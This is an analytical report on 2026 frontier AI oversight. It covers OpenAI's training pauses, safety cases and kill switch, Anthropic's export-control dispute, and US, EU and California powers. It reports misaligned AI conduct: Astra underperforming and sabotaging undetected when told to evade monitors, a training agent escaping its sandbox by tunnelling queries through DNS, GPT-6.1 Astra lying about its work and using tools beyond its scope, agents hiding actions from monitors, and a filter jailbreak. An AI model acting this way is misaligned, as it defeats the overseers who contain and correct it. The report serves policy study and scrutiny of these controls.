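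These are large improvements, but OpenAI also found that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI says these results come mostly from tests in which the model was instructed to hide. Still, they weaken two parts of the argument for release. The monitors are supposed to catch whatever alignment training misses, and capability tests could be less reliable if the model can underperform unnoticed.

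### The September pause

The next halt began with a search task on 20 September, when an OpenAI research model was in training with access to a stored copy of the web and supposedly none to the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes the incident, based on OpenAI's report. The model had to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues, but its search tool returned unrelated results. The model guessed that the question came from a public benchmark, found the benchmark's files in the stored web pages, and looked for the answer there without success.

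The agent then began to test its network access. A filter blocked its attempt to contact a public chatbot directly. But the training environment could still send queries to the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses, and those queries reached the live internet. The agent put questions inside DNS queries and used a public service to forward them to a chatbot. After it extended its wait from 6 to 19 seconds, it received an answer to a test question about the capital of France. It sent 18 more questions, including four about how to search the web, open websites or set up a wider connection.

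OpenAI's monitoring detected this, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, which left staff unsure whether it was supposed to stop. Someone shut it down manually about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement.

OpenAI says the resulting halt lasted 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October. It covered all training and testing of the company's most capable models, and all use of them with tools. But OpenAI at first stopped only the affected run. According to the Los Angeles Times, it decided on the wider pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal government websites over the summer. If that date is right, other runs may have continued for up to five days behind a network filter that OpenAI knew had a gap.

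During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training. The agents also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. OpenAI added two independent blocks, either of which would have stopped the DNS trick. It permanently ended the training of the model involved, although the reward signal had already penalised what the model did.

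### Safety cases and the 35-second stop

OpenAI's written safety case for the September run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. Having the assumptions in writing let OpenAI identify which one had failed and look for the same gap elsewhere, although it did not prevent the escape.

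On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, an aspiration, because each new level of ability can bring behaviour nobody predicted. According to thezvi's summary, the guidelines cover containment, monitoring, alignment tests, recorded dissent and the ability to undo a training run. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would all have to approve. To these, thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the approvals do not all come from one level of management.

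In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each job gets an identification number, and every time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. A stop order withdraws that permission. The check covers every research job, so it works even if researchers have not written a working stop command into their own code. If Control Room fails, all requests fail too. A job that uses agents must also have an approved safety case.

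Output can continue for up to 35 seconds after a stop order, because the system briefly stores recent permissions to handle the number of requests. Stopping this quickly would have made a large difference in September, but only after somebody gave the order. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff have 30 minutes to decide whether a top-priority alert is a false alarm, so the decision is likely to take far longer than the shutdown. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* notes that Control Room also does not prevent a model from attempting something risky.

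OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it moves from employees to customers. The first review matters because employees can give a model access to the wider internet, their Slack messages, and the company's code and internal infrastructure. A model used only inside OpenAI may therefore be able to reach more valuable targets than one running on a customer's laptop. OpenAI says the Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and the board's committee may oversee them, but this does not guarantee that either body examines every case.

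### A model withheld for its behaviour

At the end of September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, that the model had become more deceptive and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. It had also got worse at staying within its scope, continuing without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said that the September pause did not cover this model, and that the company hoped to train the same base model further for future releases.

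No capability threshold would have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, because a threshold measures what a model can do and not how readily it does things nobody asked for. A model can be no better at hacking than its predecessor and still be less safe to release. Ability still affects how much harm an agent can do when it oversteps its instructions. An agent that can only edit documents may merely annoy a user, but one with cyber abilities like Astra's could break into another company. A developer should therefore demand stronger evidence of good behaviour as ability rises, which OpenAI says it now does.

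The decision is less convincing as evidence of restraint, because a company with no interest in safety might also decline to sell an assistant that lies about its work. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

### Withholding a discovery

A developer may also have to decide whether to publish what its model finds. Suppose a model under test discovered a mathematical weakness in a cryptographic method that protects much of the internet. The developer could publish the details or announce only that the weakness exists.

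Someone who finds an ordinary software flaw can report it privately to the program's maintainers. A weakness in a cryptographic method is harder to handle this way because it affects every product that uses the method, and many separate organisations have to replace the method. Publishing the details would help attackers long before most of those organisations had replaced it. But if the details were kept secret, outside cryptographers could not check how serious the weakness was, and a company that did not know which method was affected could not decide which systems to replace first.

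The finding also might not stay secret. Another developer's model could find the same weakness, and rivals would learn that there was something to find even from an announcement that gave no details. The model that made the discovery might also repeat it for anyone who gained access, so the developer would have to protect the model as carefully as the finding, at least until work to replace the old cryptography was well advanced.

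### Triggers at Anthropic and Google

Under an earlier, stricter rule, Anthropic had committed to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outpaced its ability to control them. Axios reports that the company rolled back this commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world might be less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards.

That argument is reasonable for a year-long pause, which could let a careless rival take the lead, but much weaker for a pause of a few weeks. Anthropic has made costly decisions since then, keeping Mythos Preview from general release in April and stopping all its cyber tests in July. It appears to have made both at its own discretion. Now that it has dropped the commitment, outsiders can no longer point to a broken rule if it decides differently next time.

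Anthropic's thresholds have more often led to extra protection than to a halt. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger defences against jailbreaks and theft of the weights. That spring Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it had released as a preview in March, had passed the early-warning level for cyberattacks in Google's own framework. A model is meant to reach that level before it reaches the actual threshold, so releasing the model did not necessarily break Google's rules, but it shows that the level serves as a warning and does not stop a release.

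In August 2026, Axios wrote that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its models because of its cyber abilities. If that is right, neither Anthropic nor Google had done so, although both had models with considerable offensive cyber abilities.

### Can a developer judge itself?

The most detailed criticism of OpenAI's decisions comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the company's restructuring into a public benefit corporation. It objects that OpenAI designated Astra as Critical without first updating the Preparedness Framework, which still contained no safeguards for that level. The company therefore had to improvise those safeguards.

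This was not quite a broken promise, because OpenAI had said only that it expected to update the framework. But the criticism is right about the more important point. The framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI specified new controls, paused only the work that failed to meet them, and judged for itself that the controls were good enough. A standard would have been harder to fit to the company's plans if it had been written a year earlier, before anyone had a finished model to sell.

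The campaign also compares the Preparedness Framework with the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements. Breaking the Frontier Governance Framework can bring penalties under California law. But the commitment to stop developing a Critical model appears only in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI can rewrite after advice from a group that its leadership appoints. OpenAI says it keeps the Preparedness Framework separate so that its own practices can go further than the law demands. That is a legitimate reason, but it means nobody outside the company can enforce OpenAI's strongest promise.

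The framework allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, find that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

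Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its requests for more data had caused other delays, and he reported no pushback from the company. His testimony is the best evidence that someone other than OpenAI's leadership can slow a release. But he did not name the models or give the reasons, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee has its own staff. Every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board.

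The delays that OpenAI disclosed between July and October provide another test.

| What OpenAI stopped | Main reason | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for release | The Hugging Face incident and signs of misalignment | Smaller runs resumed under stricter controls |
| The largest planned training run | The same concerns, and possible Critical ability in Astra | Restarted on 28 August |
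| Astra work below the new security standard | Possible Critical ability | Work resumed as engineers moved it to secure environments |
| Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | The escape of 20 September | Resumed on 1 October, without the model that escaped |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and exceeding its scope | Cancelled; further training of the base model planned |

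Measured cyber ability was clearly the main reason for only one of the five decisions. In most of the others, OpenAI acted after a model had misbehaved or escaped. This counts against the hope that thresholds will make developers stop before something goes wrong, though it shows that OpenAI will stop for reasons its framework did not cover.

OpenAI says the new security requirements were very expensive and delayed its research, and thezvi judged that cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra left Anthropic in a strong position with Opus 5.5. A company that cared only about its lead would presumably have done less. But the two general pauses lasted 14 and 11 days, and OpenAI released Astra within a month of first suspecting that it was Critical, so nobody has yet seen what the company would do if safety required it to wait six months. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a lawsuit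 in which California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and cites 80 incidents as showing a loss of control.

Outside testers can check some of OpenAI's judgements. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that study AI models, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will place six people inside the company for four months to find out, among other things, whether training has rewarded models for working covertly against their developers.

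The terms limit what the public will learn. Thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for this merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Thezvi welcomes the scheme but thinks it falls short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

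In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, and by then training had been running again for three weeks.

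Newman and colleagues argue that companies should not decide alone what is safe enough, and that governments, academics and civil society should help set and oversee the thresholds. Developers can reply that outsiders know less about an unfinished model and would often decide too slowly. OpenAI went from its first worrying results on Astra to a partial halt within days. The developers' reply is a good argument for letting them stop their own work immediately, but it doesn't apply to restarting, when there is time for someone else to check the evidence. The published terms for OpenAI's outside assessors give them no say in whether to restart.

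## Government powers over cyber-capable models

OpenAI's outside assessors can only advise the company. A government can compel it, but only if a law covers what officials want to control. When US officials became alarmed about a cyber-capable model in June 2026, no statute let them block its release, so they turned to export controls, which are usually meant to keep goods and technology away from foreign rivals. Since August, the European Union has been able to restrict or recall a model. California can make developers publish safety rules and follow them, but it can't order a model off the market.

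### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to create classified tests of cyber ability and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed the threshold. A developer can ask for that decision while a model is still in development. The developer can then give the government up to 30 days of access to the model before any other trusted partner gets it, and help officials choose those partners.

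Under this scheme, the government measures capability and has a say in early access, but developers can decline to take part. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder to train a model to pass them, but it also prevents outside researchers from judging whether the threshold is sensible. In August, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) described the framework as built behind closed doors.

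The administration considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The order accordingly states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence. Officials therefore gained no new licensing power, but they kept their existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of these ten days later.

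The order also makes differential access a government policy. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, with companies taking part voluntarily.

### Why Anthropic switched off two models

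Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, it received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses these letters to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Export rules generally count people as foreign if they are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, so the requirement covered some of Anthropic's own staff. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the department threatened to prosecute if Anthropic did not comply.

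The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including the Americans the order did not cover. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

Checking nationality at login would not have been enough. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that many requests reach a model through other companies' software or through autonomous agents. A foreign employee may use an internal tool without knowing which model it runs on. The problem applied even to Mythos 5, which only a few vetted partners could use, because vetting an organisation doesn't establish the nationality of everyone who works there.

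### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick cited foreign espionage as the reason. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. Kessler said the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this work belonged elsewhere in the department and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

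Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that other officials, mostly anonymous, blamed the controls on Anthropic's conduct. They said Amazon and five other companies had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that gave access to Mythos 5's full cyber abilities. They also said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new executive order, and that the company then dismissed the government's concerns. They thought Anthropic could have avoided export controls by engaging more seriously.

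If the officials were right about the bypass, they had good reason to act quickly. Only filters kept Fable 5's users from using its full offensive cyber abilities. A foreign intelligence service could have collected exploits for as long as the bypass worked, and it would still have had them after Anthropic fixed the filters.

Anthropic disputed what the bypass had achieved. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The method had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. In later tests, much weaker models found the same flaws and reproduced the single exploit, which supported the company's view.

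A source close to Anthropic also told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes. The source denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

Anthropic obeyed the order but argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses, so Anthropic believed the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It still wanted officials to have the power to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

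The public evidence about the jailbreak favours Anthropic. The company named the models it had tested and said what each could do, while the government published no comparable results. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the safeguards in place before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with a bypass that gave access to all of Mythos 5's capabilities. But CAISI's verdict is public only through Anthropic's account, and officials may have had classified evidence. Both sides' accounts of who was slow to respond on 12 June rely on unnamed sources.

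### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A BIS regulation lets the bureau require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The law firm thinks the models' reported abilities provide a factual basis for concern about that risk, but says nobody had ever used these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

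It is also unclear whether Anthropic exports anything when a customer in Canada prompts its model and gets an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a company makes a "deemed export" when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. An engineer who handles the model's weights has probably received the technology, but a customer sees only answers. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service that its rules don't cover.

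Mayer Brown adds that BIS took a similar view of cloud software in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014. A bill pending in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think BIS lacks that power now.

Commerce could reply that customers can extract the technology through distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to ordinary software, where a skilled engineer can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet BIS does not treat giving a foreign person the finished program as a deemed export. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has separately suggested that a particular answer could be controlled technology if someone needs it to develop a controlled item. That theory might cover some exploit code, but Lutnick's letter restricted whole models and identified no controlled items that their answers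 were needed to develop.

If these arguments are right, the government's authority is strongest over foreign employees who handle the weights and weakest over foreign customers, whose access was the main reason for the order.

Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether unrestricted models had the same ability and whether the department had tested all models against one standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether it had followed the consultation and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technology. Kessler told Congress in July that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the interagency review that BIS uses for licences. Kessler's statement describes the bureau's practice but doesn't settle what the Act requires.

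A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so a court had little time to rule on it. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead use a holding category in its control list to publish technical criteria for the models that concern it. That would put a capability threshold into export law, and every developer could check whether its models met it.

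### How the order ended

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), he had decided that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for some trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The exemption covered a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) quotes the letter as recording Anthropic's promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without further detail.

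Lutnick withdrew the controls for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the reason he gave, which was BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented". By then Anthropic had trained the classifier that blocks Amazon's technique, and CAISI had tested it.

Anthropic also announced that it would give the government early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to the model's safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also committed to telling officials about significant jailbreaks, sharing its threat reports before publishing them, and providing staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this work had begun nearly two years earlier. Neither Lutnick's explanation nor Anthropic's makes clear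 which commitments, if any, were conditions for lifting the order.

Commerce restricted who could use the models and lifted the restriction after Anthropic changed a filter. Officials could not directly order a better filter, but they got one by controlling access. They still had influence after the order ended. Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence after 30 June, yet Quartz (2026) reported on 9 July that only a narrow set of American organisations had it, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on wider access.

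### The government's part in releasing GPT-5.6 Sol

Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 but did not order it to, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the government acted because the model had "Mythos-like" ability and officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, did not reach the company's Critical threshold. In OpenAI's tests, the model found flaws in two browsers but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

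OpenAI began a limited release on 26 June with about 20 partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had told the government about the partners' participation. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says the government also approved access customer by customer. OpenAI objected to making this process the norm because it kept good tools from cyber defenders and other users.

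CAISI then tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Altman called the process a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns for the company to resolve. OpenAI then released the model publicly on 9 July.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a source described the outcome as a green light, but that a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. The official is probably right about the law, since nobody has reported a binding order against OpenAI. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and it held back the public release for 13 days at the government's request. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

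The review also couldn't have prevented an accident in OpenAI's own tests, because it examined the model's public safeguards and those tests ran without them. The day before the public release, agents in those tests regained the internet access that they used to break into Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved.

### The government as a customer

Trump's other AI directive that month, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), concerns models that the government uses for defence and intelligence. It requires agencies to buy the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers, develop standard testing methods, and plan a test range for national-security uses. The public text gives officials no power to stop or delay a private release, although it provides for a classified annex.

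The memorandum offers developers help protecting their models. Agencies are to partner with willing companies, and the work may include sharing threat intelligence, vetting staff, testing defences together and securing data centres. This could make weights harder to steal and models harder to distil, without forcing companies to accept government control.

For suppliers, the contract terms matter more. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that military missions depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers for up to a year.

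A commander has good reason not to want a supplier to switch off a system during an operation. But developers normally change the filter as soon as they find a serious jailbreak, and they can close an account when they see misuse. Under these terms, a developer could not do either on its own for a system the military depends on, so the government would have to monitor its own use more carefully.

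### The European Union and California

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that level. Developers must test these models, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The accompanying code of practice lists cyberattacks among the risks its signatories must always assess.

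Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model through its public interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. It can then ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

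The Commission's power is much closer than US export law to the power Anthropic said governments should have, because EU law states the duties in advance and provides for technical evaluation. It is presumably also slower. It covers only the EU market, so a model withdrawn there could remain on sale in the United States. A recall also cannot retrieve downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

It is unclear whether the Act covers a powerful model that only a company's own employees use. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. One of its explanatory recitals also exempts some purely internal uses, but says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

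California's Senate Bill 53 explicitly covers developers' internal use of their models. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of these internal-use risks.

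State officials cannot order a developer to stop. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing. The law also defines reportable incidents narrowly, covering loss of control of a model if someone is killed or injured, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, where nobody was hurt, might not qualify.

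| Government power | What officials can require | Control it acts on | Models used only inside a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls, as used in June | A licence for access by foreign persons | Access | Covers foreign employees, but not US staff |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing, because developers volunteer | Capability testing and early access | Developers may submit models still in development |
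| NSPM-11 | Terms in government contracts | Capability testing, and the supplier's control over access and filters | Does not cover a developer's private work |
| EU AI Act | Information, evaluation, risk reduction, restriction or recall | Capability testing, access and filters, with security for the weights | Uncertain, and there is nothing to recall before release |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | A published framework, compliance with it, and incident reports | Whatever controls the developer promises, including containment | Covers them, but officials cannot order a halt |

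Governments give the least direct attention to containment during testing. California's law addresses it most directly, but lets the developer decide how strong a sandbox should be.

### Who is responsible for the harness

Existing law has no role that clearly covers people who build harnesses, as Riegler and colleagues point out. They call for these builders to assess what they build. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes responsible for it as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. A harness may leave the weights unchanged and require no training. Its builder might count as the provider of an AI system, but the heaviest duties for systems apply to listed uses such as hiring and border control, which do not include finding software flaws. California's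 law applies to companies that train frontier models, and Lutnick's June letter named two models and no other software.

Criminal law still applies to anyone who uses a harness to break into a computer, but it does not require builders to measure what a harness can do before publishing it. Such a duty would be hard to design, because harnesses are ordinary software and thousands of people write them for defensive work. The law could exempt weak harnesses, but builders would have to run expensive tests to find out whether theirs qualified.

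### The Wassenaar precedent

Governments have tried to control attack software before. About 40 countries coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement. In December 2013 they added tools for creating, controlling or delivering "intrusion software" to the list of controlled items. They did this mainly because companies were selling spyware to repressive governments. The US Commerce Department proposed its own version of these controls in May 2015.

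Security researchers objected that the wording also covered tools they used to test defences. They feared they would need a licence to share details of a flaw with a foreign software maker, or even with a foreign colleague in the same office. Google said it might have to apply for thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. That year, uncertainty about Japan's rules led Hewlett-Packard to withdraw its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo where researchers would have demonstrated new flaws.

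The United States never put the 2015 proposal into force. In 2017 the Wassenaar countries added exemptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks, and a revised US rule with a broad exception for defensive work took effect in 2022. Most of the harm researchers described was therefore a forecast, although the contest was a real, if small, loss.

The order of June 2026 is better evidence that export controls can hurt defenders, because it took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to find and fix their own flaws. The exemption of 26 June, which let trusted partners' foreign employees use the model, corrected the same kind of mistake that the Wassenaar countries had taken four years to fix. The mistake was easier to correct this time because one company controlled all access to the model. A rule on harnesses would cover software that anyone can copy, as the intrusion-software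 rules did, so it would need exemptions for defenders from the start.

### Current proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed new federal powers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

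The plan would fill the gap that the events of July exposed, because it covers models before their release. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed it as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. He has a point, because a large company can pay for evaluators and absorb delays more easily than a new competitor can. But the plan is aimed at frontier developers, who already spend vast sums, and the power to block training would apply to Anthropic too.

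Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would give the government less power. According to The Next Web, officials could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state law was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

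A court hearing would have helped Anthropic in June because the government would have had to show what the jailbreak could do. A hearing would be less useful when early tests only suggest that a model is dangerous. OpenAI restricted its work on Astra because it could not rule out Critical ability, but that is far from proof of an imminent catastrophe. A judge might accept weaker evidence for a brief suspension than for a permanent ban, but the reported standard is the same for both.

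Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, and it has not become law. It would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. An article in the magazine Reason argued that the bill would criminalise systems people already use.

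The bill would set in law which abilities a model may have, so people could face penalties based on capability tests. Those tests can miss an ability that a better harness later brings out, so a developer might break the law without changing its model. In November, Casar called a narrower measure, a ban on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That ban alone would not stop a developer from training or releasing a model that writes exploits.
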